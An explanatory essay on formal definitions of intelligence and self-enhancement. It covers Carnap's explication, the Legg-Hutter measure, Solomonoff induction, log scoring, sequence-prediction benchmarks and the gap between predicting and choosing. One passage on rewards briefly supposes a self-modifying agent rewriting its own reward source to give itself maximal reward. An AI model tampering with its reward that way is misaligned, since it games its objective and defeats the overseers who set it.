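# Formal definitions of intelligence and of self-enhancement, and why successful prediction is not enough

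## What a formal definition of intelligence has to do

A formal definition of intelligence is a mathematical rule that scores, or at least ranks, every possible agent without relying on human test results. An agent here is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Computer scientists want such a rule so that they can compare very different systems on one scale. They can also use it to judge whether an agent that changed its own program, goals or hardware has improved, because the changed agent counts as a new agent in the ranking and can be compared with the old one.

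### Test scores and definitions

Psychologists started from tests. Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and scored each child against others of the same age. William Stern then turned the result into a quotient, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a 10-year-old who performed like a normal 12-year-old had an IQ of 120. Test makers no longer use mental age and instead fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100.

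People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Charles Spearman attributed these correlations to a common factor, which he called g, for general intelligence. Researchers derive g from the test results of a human population rather than stipulating it, so a population of machines might show a different factor or none.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) counts IQ tests among the most stable and reliable tests in psychology, and as good predictors of academic performance. But an IQ is a position within a group, which is less suitable for measuring machines, because their performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and the group changes whenever somebody builds a better one. Even for humans, test makers have to recalculate the average because test performance rises from one generation to the next. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of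 intelligence*, cites figures of 5 to 25 points for this rise, known as the Flynn effect. Chen also notes that a machine trained on material from the test can score well on it without any matching ability elsewhere.

A formal definition of intelligence has to specify in advance what counts as success, which environments the agent has to succeed in, and how much weight each one gets. People who design intelligence tests also have to choose weights. A test that emphasizes logic puzzles and one that emphasizes vocabulary can rank the same two people differently, and the choice between them depends partly on culture.

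A definition this general may make intelligence a quantity that nobody can compute. Legg and Hutter accept this and defend it by comparison with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of statistical tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all, and the definition would be worthless. They argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and admit that tests only approximate it. This is a good argument against equating intelligence with a test score, but it does not show that any given untestable definition is worth having. Showing that requires a standard for judging definitions.

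### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had the same difficulty with the word "probability", and in 1950 he described a general method for resolving it. The method, which he called explication, replaces a vague concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). Carnap listed four requirements for the explicatum.

- **Similarity to the explicandum.** In most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one. "Considerable differences are permitted", though, when they serve the other aims.
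- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept have to fit it into a well-connected system of scientific concepts. Carnap sympathised with Arne Naess's test, on which one expression is more precise than another if its admissible interpretations are only some of the other's.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should help people formulate many general statements: empirical laws if it is an empirical concept, theorems if it is a logical one.
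- **Simplicity.** This comes last, and mostly serves to choose between candidates that do equally well on the rest.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* uses the word "planet" as an example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight of the nine recognised planets met this definition and Pluto did not. It would be odd to ask whether the astronomers got the answer right, because the old word was too vague to settle whether Pluto was a planet. Carnap's general point is that since the explicandum is inexact, no explicatum can match it exactly, and one can only ask whether a proposal is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals, for some purpose. One word may have several explicata for different purposes.

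Peter Strawson objected that this changes the subject, because someone puzzled about an ordinary concept is given a different concept and remains puzzled. Carnap replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement recounts, that many such puzzles arise from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them exactly. Both points apply to intelligence. The exact concept is enough to determine whether a modified agent scores higher on a stated measure. But whether the agent has become more intelligent in the sense that people cared about beforehand depends on how similar the exact concept is to the ordinary one, and similarity is the requirement that commentators dispute most.

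Carnap also sorted concepts into classificatory ones ("warm"), comparative ones ("warmer than") and quantitative ones (a temperature of 25 degrees). He thought quantitative concepts were generally the most fruitful, but allowed for exceptions. Psychologists, for example, have defined some quantities by exact test procedures, then dropped them after finding no laws that connected them with anything else.

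### Six definitions compared

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adapted the four requirements to definitions of artificial intelligence. Chen, at the University of Tokyo, has since applied them to six definitions of intelligence in general, looking for one suitable for comparing humans and machines fairly.

| Intelligence as | What Chen finds in its favour | What Chen finds against it |
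|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Testable, with a long record in psychology | Excludes anyone who cannot sit the test; machine scores may not carry over to other tasks |
| Solving complex problems | Close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" has no exact meaning across subjects |
| Maximising reward | Simple; useful in machine learning | People and machines do not value the same rewards |
| Adapting to many environments | Widely endorsed by researchers | So broad that viruses and tardigrades qualify |
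| Learning efficiently | Gives no credit for sheer volume of training data | Ranks children above adults; learning curves can cross |
| Predicting accurately | Easy to check; accounts for planning | Leaves out acting on the prediction |

Chen's own proposal repairs the last entry in the table by adding the ability to benefit from one's predictions. The table is more useful as a list of known weak points than as a set of verdicts, some of which are shaky. For instance, Chen objects that reward maximisation overvalues greedy agents, which take the largest reward they can at each step. That is true only if each step is scored separately. A definition can score the total reward instead, which favours an agent that gives up a small reward now for a larger one later. Chen replies that a high total might be due to luck. That is possible in a single world, but luck has little effect on an average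 over many worlds.

Chen and Carnap also mean different things by fruitfulness. Chen checks whether researchers can test a definition with reasonable resources and whether the test results match performance outside the test, whereas Carnap asked for laws and theorems. An uncomputable measure does badly by Chen's criterion but may do very well by Carnap's, because mathematicians can prove a great deal about quantities they cannot calculate. Much of the disagreement about formal definitions is about which kind of fruitfulness they should have. The literature is unlikely to converge soon. In a 2018 survey of experts that Chen cites, the most popular of nine definitions was Wang's, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and only 56 per cent of respondents agreed with it.

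### An agent in two rooms

Most formal definitions share a basic setup, which a simple example can show. An agent starts in the red room of a world with two rooms, one red and one blue. At each step it sees the colour of the room it is in (its *observation*) and either stays or crosses to the other room (its *action*). It then receives a *reward* of 1 if the room it is now in has food, and 0 otherwise. The run lasts four steps.

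The *environment* is the rule that determines what the agent sees and receives. Here the agent is in one of two possible worlds, but it does not know in advance which one. In the steady world, the food is always in the blue room. In the alternating world, the food is in the blue room at steps 1 and 3 and in the red room at steps 2 and 4.

A *policy* is the rule by which everything the agent has seen, received and done so far determines its next action. Three policies will do:

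- Settle: go to the blue room and stay there.
- Pace: change rooms at every step.
- Probe: go to the blue room and stay for step 2. If food appears again, stay for good. If it does not, stay for step 3 and cross for step 4.

A *prior* assigns a weight to each possible world before the agent has observed anything. A policy's score is its total reward in each world times that world's weight, summed over all the worlds. With a weight of 3/4 on the steady world, Settle scores 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 2 = 3.5.

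| Policy | Reward in steady world | Reward in alternating world | Score, steady world weighted 3/4 | Score, steady world weighted 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pace | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Probe | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.25 |

Legg and Hutter set up the general case the same way, but with probabilities instead of certainties. They write the agent as π, which gives the probability of each action after any history, and the environment as μ, which gives the probability of each observation and reward. This covers the two worlds above as well as one where food turns up in the blue room nine times out of ten. Two programs that always behave alike have the same policy and therefore the same score, however they arrive at their actions, even if one takes a thousand times as long to run.

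Legg and Hutter use rewards to give an agent its goal, much as dog trainers do. An agent with a built-in goal would have only that one, and explaining a goal in words requires an agent that understands language. In an earlier account, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) acknowledge that this is a simplification, because reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans that interpretation happens inside the body, as with pain. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless, so they have the environment supply the reward. This is a substantial assumption for an agent that can rewrite itself, since it might also rewrite whatever produces the reward.

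### Weighing worlds by their simplicity

A definition of intelligence that covers every world a computer could simulate must assign weights to infinitely many worlds. It cannot weight them equally, because any equal positive weight would add up to infinity. The usual solution is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on it. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but that answer is correct only if we prefer simple rules. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

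A definition that uses simplicity needs a way to measure it. The standard measure is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen *reference machine* print that string. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program.

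A program that prints a trillion 0s needs only a loop and the number one trillion, which fits into 40 bits. If the trillion digits come from coin tosses instead, beginning 111010110000010 and continuing without any pattern, then in all likelihood no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

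Just as a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, a world's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that specifies its rule. The Legg-Hutter measure uses a prior that gives each world a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights depend on how complex a world is, not on how hard it is to do well there. For example, if a very complex world gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score in it.

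No program can compute K for every string. K also depends on the reference machine, but changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed translator lets one machine run programs written for another. Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. It hardly matters for a string of a trillion digits, but it can matter a good deal for worlds with very short programs, which get most of the weight.

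### From ranking agents to ranking changes

Now suppose the agent in the two rooms can replace its own policy. If it switches from Settle to Probe before the first step, it loses nothing in the steady world and gains one reward in the alternating world, so the change is an improvement under any prior that gives the alternating world some weight. If it switches from Probe to Pace, it loses two rewards in the steady world and gains one in the alternating world. That change is an improvement only if the prior gives the steady world less than a third of the weight.

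A formal definition of intelligence can rank agents by a partial order or a total order. A partial order can leave two agents unranked. For example, if an agent ranks higher only when it does at least as well in every world and better in some, Probe ranks above Settle, but Probe and Pace are unranked. In a total order, any two agents are either tied or one ranks higher. Any definition that gives each agent a single number produces a total order, so it evaluates every change an agent could make to itself, even when the result depends entirely on the weights. A partial order avoids that dependence by leaving such changes undecided. What Carnap called a comparative concept is enough to rank changes. The comparison also came before the number historically, since Legg and Hutter derived their number from an "intelligence order relation" in Hutter's earlier work.

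A *self-modification* is a change an agent makes to its own program, goals, prior or hardware. It is *self-enhancement* if the agent then ranks higher by a stated definition of intelligence, so the same change can be self-enhancement under one definition and damage under another.

Moving from ranking agents to ranking changes adds a complication, because the effect of a change depends on when the agent makes it. Over a whole run in the alternating world, Pace earns 4 and Settle earns 2. But suppose an agent follows Settle for two steps and then switches to Pace. It earns nothing from step 3 onwards, because it leaves the blue room just as the food returns there and misses the food again at step 4. Under Settle it would have collected one more reward. A ranking that compares agents from the first step can therefore favour a change that does harm when the agent makes it. To rank changes properly,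 one has to specify when the change happens, what the agent has experienced by then, and how that history has shifted the weights on the worlds it might be in.

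## Intelligence as accurate prediction across possible worlds

Of the six definitions that Chen compared, accurate prediction is among the easiest to check, because a forecast can be compared with what happens. It also doesn't require deciding what counts as success, as every definition based on success does. Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple. Nobody can tell whether either of them ordered well without knowing what they like. But if they both predict which pizza the waiter will bring, anyone who sees the pizza can check both predictions. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the two tastes in pizza to illustrate this difference. Two minds with the same information tend to converge on the same predictions as they get better at predicting, but two minds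 that are equally good at getting what they want may want completely different things.

To turn this into a definition, one needs a rule for scoring a forecast and a way to average the scores over possible worlds.

### Scoring a forecast

The obvious rule is to reward a forecaster in proportion to the number it gave to whatever happened. A machine trained on that rule would soon learn to give every possibility an enormous number. Requiring the numbers to add up to 100 per cent prevents this but leaves a subtler fault. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 80 per cent. If it reports 80 per cent for rain and 20 per cent for dry weather, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it reports 100 per cent for rain, its expected reward is 0.8. So it does better by claiming a certainty it does not have. (If Anyone Builds It gives 0.64 for the honest report, which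 omits the 0.04 from dry days, but the conclusion is the same.)

The log score removes this incentive. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and its negative is a loss, which is in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A forecaster that gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 loses two. The forecaster who believes in an 80 per cent chance of rain can expect these losses:

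| Reported chance of rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

A forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting their actual belief, whatever it is. If they believe the chance of rain is 0.8 and report r, raising r reduces the expected loss from rainy days at a rate proportional to 0.8/r and increases the expected loss from dry days at a rate proportional to 0.2/(1 − r). The two rates are equal only when r is 0.8. The expected loss is then 0.72 bits, which is due to the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather. Reporting 0.6 adds another 0.13 bits, and mathematicians call this increase the relative entropy between the belief and the report.

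Under some other scores, too, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. The quadratic score, for example, squares the difference between each reported probability and the result (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares. But only the log score also gives the same total however one splits up a question. For example, a forecaster predicting two tosses of a fair coin might give each side 1/2 and each of the four possible pairs 1/4. Under the log score, the forecaster loses two bits whether the examiner asks about each toss separately (one bit per toss) or about the pair. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster loses 1 if asked about each toss separately and 0.75 if asked about the pair.

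The same holds when the questions depend on each other, as long as the forecaster takes the first answer into account when answering the second. If it assigns probability 0.8 to a blue sky and then, knowing the sky is blue, 0.9 to dry ground, it loses 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.47 bits when both turn out true. It would lose the same amount if it had assigned 0.72 to "blue and dry" from the start. This is useful in a definition of intelligence because an agent's experience doesn't come divided into questions. An examiner can score a video frame by frame or pixel by pixel and get the same total.

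*If Anyone Builds It* concludes that the log score is, roughly speaking, the only really good way to score predictions. That is right for anyone who insists that splitting a question into smaller ones should not change the total score. However, if an outcome the forecaster had ruled out happens even once, the log score penalizes it more than any number of good forecasts can offset. Someone who finds this too harsh has a reason to prefer the quadratic score.

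### Averaging the score over worlds

An agent might forecast well only because its world happens to suit it, so the definition averages its score over many possible worlds. Suppose a forecaster only watches the two rooms from earlier and predicts at each step which one will hold the food. The steady and alternating worlds both put the food in the blue room at step 1 and first differ at step 2, after which the forecaster knows which world it is in. Its whole loss therefore depends on the probability it gives to the blue room at step 2.

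| Chance given to blue at step 2 | Loss in steady world | Loss in alternating world | Average, steady world weighted 3/4 | Average, steady world weighted 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 1.60 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 1.60 | 0.81 |

The best forecast repeats the weight that the prior gives to the steady world. This follows from the argument about honest reports, because the weighted worlds together give a single set of probabilities for what will happen, and a forecaster gets the best expected log score by reporting exactly those probabilities. To do this, it predicts with the weighted average of all the worlds' predictions. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to update the weights, multiplying each world's weight by the probability that world gave to the observation and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1.

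The table also shows how much the forecaster loses by not knowing which world it is in. When the steady world has a weight of 3/4, the best forecaster loses 0.42 bits there (−log₂ 3/4) and 2 bits in the alternating world (−log₂ 1/4). In general, the best forecaster's extra loss, compared with a forecaster that knew the true world from the start, is never more than the negative logarithm of that world's weight. The definition needs weights because if all binary sequences of a given length count equally, no forecaster does better on average than one that always gives a probability of 1/2.

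### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff applied this method to every world that a computer could simulate. His predictor, now called Solomonoff induction, is a mixture of all computable worlds, with the same simplicity prior that the Legg-Hutter measure uses. One can also define the mixture by imagining a universal machine that runs a program made of coin tosses. The probability M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with the string x:

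M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The two versions agree up to a constant factor. To predict the next symbol after x, Solomonoff induction compares M(x0) with M(x1). If x is 0101010101, most of the weight belongs to short programs that repeat 01 forever, so it predicts 0 with high probability. Programs that print the same ten digits and then do something else are longer, so they have less weight.

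The bound on its errors takes two steps. First, the mixture contains the true world with a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, so it gives any history at least that fraction of the probability that the true world gives it. Taking logarithms, its total expected loss exceeds that of somebody who knew the true world by at most K bits, even over an infinitely long run. Second, for binary sequences, the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1 is never more than (ln 2)/2 times the extra expected loss at that step. Adding up all the steps gives

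total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(true world)

For a world of 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 35, so the expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500, out of infinitely many. If the world is deterministic and the predictor always guesses the likelier symbol, it makes at most 100 mistakes, because each mistake adds at least one bit to a total loss that cannot exceed 100 bits.

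The bound does not restrict when mistakes happen, so the predictor's record can never show that it has made its last one. The bound also applies to the distance between the predicted and true probabilities, not between the predictions and the outcomes. If the world is a biased coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, Solomonoff induction learns that probability but still has an average log loss of about 0.72 bits per toss, as would a predictor that knew the probability from the start.

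Legg (2008) writes in *Machine Super Intelligence* that the problem of induction might count as solved if Solomonoff's model were computable. Few definitions of intelligence come with both a known best performer and such a strong guarantee about its errors. Researchers have shown that, in some settings, a comparable guarantee of fast learning is impossible for agents that also act. Legg considers the restriction to passive observers the main theoretical limitation of Solomonoff induction. Examples of passive observers are an astronomer who predicts the motion of the planets and an investor with too little money to move the stock market.

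### Prediction as compression

A forecaster can be used to compress data. If a sender and a receiver have the same forecaster, the sender can give short codes to symbols that the forecaster considers likely and long codes to unlikely ones, and the receiver can decode them by running the forecaster in step. Arithmetic coding does this and keeps the whole message within two bits of the forecaster's total loss. For a thousand tosses of the biased coin, a forecaster who reports 0.8 needs about 722 bits on average, one who reports 0.6 needs about 854, and writing down the results takes 1,000. One can also turn a code into a forecaster by treating a code of length L as a probability of 2 to the power of minus L. Better prediction by the log score and better compression are therefore the same thing. AI developers train language models with the log score, so they are in effect training them to compress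 text.

Predicting by choosing the continuation with the shortest description does not always work. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* compares Solomonoff's M with other measures of complexity. Prefix complexity, the usual version of K for finished strings, fails completely as a basis for prediction, even though most of the measures differ from one another only by a logarithmic term. Researchers have taken this closeness as a sign that the measures predict about equally well.

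A sequence of a thousand 0s shows why. The shortest program that prints the sequence, then another 0, and stops is about as long as the shortest program that prints the sequence, then a 1, and stops, because both have to specify when to stop. Their lengths therefore give almost no reason to expect another 0. M, however, includes programs that never stop. The very short program that prints 0 forever contributes its full weight to another 0, whereas any program that switches to 1 after exactly a thousand 0s is longer because it has to contain the number 1,000. The equivalence is therefore between prediction and codes for sequences that continue, and does not hold for every measure of shortness.

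### What computable predictors cannot learn

No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture exactly, so the question is how close one can get. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg studied predictors that guess the next digit of a binary sequence with unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every computable sequence has some predictor that learns it, since a program that generates the sequence can also predict it. Very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in 0s forever, no matter how irregular its beginning.

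But no computable predictor learns all computable sequences. Given any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts, so the predictor is wrong at every step. The resulting sequence is computable and hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program is just the predictor plus a short instruction. Predicting with probabilities does not help, since the program can output whichever digit the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the predictor will do no better than chance. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no program can run it.

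This means that there is no best computable predictor, because we can build a better one from any computable predictor. As long as the digits so far match the sequence that defeats the old predictor, the new one predicts the next digit of that sequence. After the first mismatch, it uses the old method. The new predictor learns everything the old one did and one more sequence. If a definition ranks predictors by which sequences they can learn, every computable predictor could enhance itself with a short patch, and so could the patched version. Under a weighted average, however, the gain might be tiny, because the extra sequence might have almost no weight.

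Legg then asked how complex a predictor has to be to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits. The answer is about n bits. The predictor cannot be much simpler, because any predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. About n bits are enough if the predictor contains the number of programs of up to n bits that produce an infinite sequence. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough digits, then predicts using one that agrees with the observations so far. Eventually the observations rule out every sequence except the right one.

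No predictor is both simple and very general, even with unlimited computing power. Legg also proved that beyond a certain level of generality, mathematicians cannot prove that a given predictor is that general. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one that some predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits, and then prints that predictor. The search program is short, because it contains only the rules of proof and the number n. But it would print a predictor that needs about n bits, which is a contradiction if n is large. The search must therefore fail, even though such predictors exist. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible once n is around 1,000, for reasonable choices of proof system and reference machine.

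The sequences that require complex predictors take extremely long to compute, so these limits are less of a problem for the predictive definition than they may seem. Legg shows that one small fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all but finitely many n. For the hundredth digit, that allows more than 10³⁰ steps. If our world can be computed within this bound, simplicity and generality are compatible. But the simple predictor is hopelessly slow, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each to predict a single digit.

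### Testing machines on sequences

Researchers have nevertheless built tests on these ideas. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes the C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, in which test-takers continue non-random sequences graded in difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so such a test needs a computable substitute. Legg and Hutter suggest Levin's Kt, which also counts a program's running time, and cite the C-Test as evidence that the approach can work. They add that few people would call a very short program simple if it took an enormous amount of time to run.

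A more recent test applies the link between prediction and compression to language models. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, a team that includes the complexity researcher Hector Zenil, gave models short sequences of numbers and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They sorted the correct answers into three kinds. A copy just prints the sequence. An ordinal answer lists the positions of the 1s. The third kind is a formula that does neither, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model has found the pattern. The score is

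φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of all answers that are pattern formulas, ordinal answers and copies. Each δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much simpler the formulas of the corresponding kind are than the sequences they reproduce. To estimate complexity, the researchers ran a very large number of small programs and counted how often each short string came out, a method they call CTM. For longer strings they used BDM, which cuts a string into pieces and combines the estimates for the pieces.

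The main results are for 100 binary sequences. A few rows show the pattern:

| System | Pattern formulas | Ordinal answers | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

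No language model scored above 0.042, and many newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored 0. Models did much better on 90 sequences of ordinary integers, but the researchers excluded these from the main ranking because they attribute the improvement to memorisation. In a separate experiment, time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a recursive pattern, Lag-Llama was right 70 per cent of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50 per cent.

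The test does not support a conclusion as strong as the one in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, which presents the findings as evidence that leading language models are still far from general intelligence or superintelligence. The perfect score in the first row of the researchers' table holds by design, since CTM and BDM also supply the measure of complexity. That row also includes AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. Copying is also a sensible answer when a short string has no pattern. Any model could have copied every sequence and scored about 0.008, so a score of 0 may reflect the kind of answer a model attempted more than its ability to predict.

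Most importantly, the test requires formulas, whereas the theorem linking compression to prediction is about probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and an examiner could score those probabilities directly. Still, the tested models, the newest of which date from late 2025, rarely wrote a short rule for an unfamiliar binary string. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a system could excel at the test and still lack common sense or goal-directed behaviour.

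### Agents that predict their own surroundings

All these tests give the subject a sequence to continue, but animals and robots mostly have to predict what they are about to perceive. Gamez (2025), in *P*, proposes a measure for them that assumes prediction is the most important component of intelligence. While the agent interacts with its normal environment, the algorithm adds up the accuracy of its predictions. It then uses Kolmogorov complexity to account for the complexity of the predictions and the perceived environment. Some such correction is necessary because an agent in an empty room could predict perfectly that nothing will change.

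Gamez wants to measure the intelligence of humans, animals and machines on a single ratio scale. Such a scale has a true zero, so twice the score would mean twice the intelligence, as with mass. An earlier paper by Gamez reviewed the limitations of IQ tests, animal tests and universal measures before turning to theories of probability and prediction in the brain. In a talk, *Prediction and Intelligence*, Gamez allowed that collections of tests are plausible for humans, because we generally agree about which human behaviours show intelligence.

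Gamez tested the algorithm in two experiments, one with an agent in a virtual maze and one with an agent that predicts time-series data, and calculated an intelligence value for each. The experiments show that the measure can be applied to two very different kinds of agent, but not yet that a doubled score means twice as much of anything people would call intelligence. The measure scores an agent in its actual environment instead of averaging over all possible worlds. This makes it much easier to apply, but an agent's score might change if it moved to another environment, even if its program stayed the same.

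Tjøstheim and Stephens argue on biological grounds that natural intelligence is approximately accurate prediction. They think Legg and Hutter's account of intelligence as success across many environments leaves out how living things achieve that success. An organism has to keep its temperature, energy and nutrients within certain limits to survive. Sensing its surroundings, processing the signals and moving all take time, so if the surroundings change faster than it can react, it has to predict. An anti-aircraft gunner similarly has to aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives. A lion that only follows an antelope's last jump will tire before it catches anything. More accurate predictions allow better choices of action, so natural selection favours organisms that make them.

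Accuracy here has two parts, trueness and precision. A predator that expects prey at a watering hole makes a true prediction if any prey comes, and a more precise one if it also expects an antelope in the morning. The log score combines both, because on a detailed question a forecaster scores well only if it concentrates its probability on a few possibilities and the right one is among them.

Their second thesis is about general intelligence, which they describe as the ability to recognise patterns, strip away the context, and carry accurate predictions over to new contexts. They cite a 2016 study by Audet and colleagues, in which urban finches were better than rural ones at solving problems and at unlearning a rule that had stopped working. Both kinds predict their own surroundings well enough to survive, but cities change more, so urban finches need predictions that work in more situations.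 This is the same idea as averaging over worlds, except that evolution selects the worlds and their weights.

The argument from reaction times shows that most animals could not survive without prediction. It is weaker support for the claim that intelligence is nearly all prediction, since the lion also has to choose where to run. Tjøstheim and Stephens's own definition of general intelligence adds the ability to transform and compare things in the mind.

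## Accurate predictions that do not help an agent choose

A definition of intelligence that scores only predictions does not assess choices, such as where a lion runs. An agent can also predict well but know nothing that matters to its decisions, or have false beliefs about actions it never tries.

### Two people who expect rain

Suppose two people look at the sky and both give rain a probability of 80 per cent. One takes an umbrella and the other leaves it by the door. If it rains, both lose 0.32 bits under the log score. Chen uses a case like this against the predictive definition, and the argument goes as follows:

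1. If intelligence is accurate prediction, two people who make the same forecasts are equally intelligent.
2. These two people make the same forecasts.
3. The one who takes the umbrella acts more intelligently.
4. A definition of intelligence should register that difference.

Chen adds that the predictive definition would count weather and earthquake forecasting systems as intelligent, which most people would not. In another of Chen's examples, a student allows 30 minutes for the walk to school and is only halfway there after 20. The student can accurately predict that they will be late, but the prediction doesn't give them a reason to run.

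Premise 3 is incomplete, because the person without the umbrella may not mind getting wet, in which case neither person has made a mistake. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% and carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of discomfort. If getting wet causes 5 units, leaving the umbrella at home causes 4 units on average, so taking it is better. If getting wet causes only 1 unit, leaving it causes 0.8 on average and is the better choice, even though the forecast is the same. The argument therefore works only if both people want to stay dry and taking the umbrella is worth the trouble to both. In that case, one of them has failed at something other than forecasting. Asking them for more forecasts doesn't reveal the mistake, because the person with the umbrella correctly expects to arrive dry and the other correctly expects to arrive wet.

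*If Anyone Builds It* connects the gap between predicting and choosing to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which rates each outcome by the agent's own goals. Observation can show that the beliefs are wrong, but not that the utility function is.

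One reply is to count action as part of prediction. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) still describe biological intelligence as accurate prediction, but they now understand intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, driven by the need to reduce uncertainty in a changing environment. They build on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly compares its predictions with sensory input. An organism can remove a mismatch by changing the prediction or by changing the world to match it. Their shorter paper, *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), uses body temperature as an example. Nerve cells measure the temperature, the hypothalamus in the brain compares it with a setpoint, and the body shivers or widens its blood vessels to return to that setpoint. If the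 setpoint is a prediction, then the person who takes an umbrella predicts staying dry and makes the prediction true.

But a setpoint works as a goal, because it is where the body needs to be, and not as a forecast in the sense of the log score. A body that has cooled to 35 degrees in a snowdrift still has a setpoint of about 37, although a good forecaster with the same information would consider 37 unlikely. Reducing error doesn't favour the umbrella either, because a person who expects to get wet and does get wet has no error to reduce, and neither does someone who sits in a dark room where nothing happens. Mixing goals into predictions can also make the predictions worse. In Aesop's fable, which If Anyone Builds It discusses, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If it later refuses an easy chance to eat them, it loses out because it let its failure change its forecast.

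Poth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by making the accuracy of a prediction depend on its usefulness for action. They also write that "prediction alone is not sufficient", since an organism has to carry its predictions over to new surroundings. A crow that hides food under leaves in a forest has to find some other cover when it moves to a riverbed. It keeps the abstract plan of hiding food and fills in new details, a step they call re-concretisation. This makes the account more plausible for animals, but usefulness for action depends on what the animal needs. Those needs come from evolution, so the account would need another source of goals for an agent that did not evolve.

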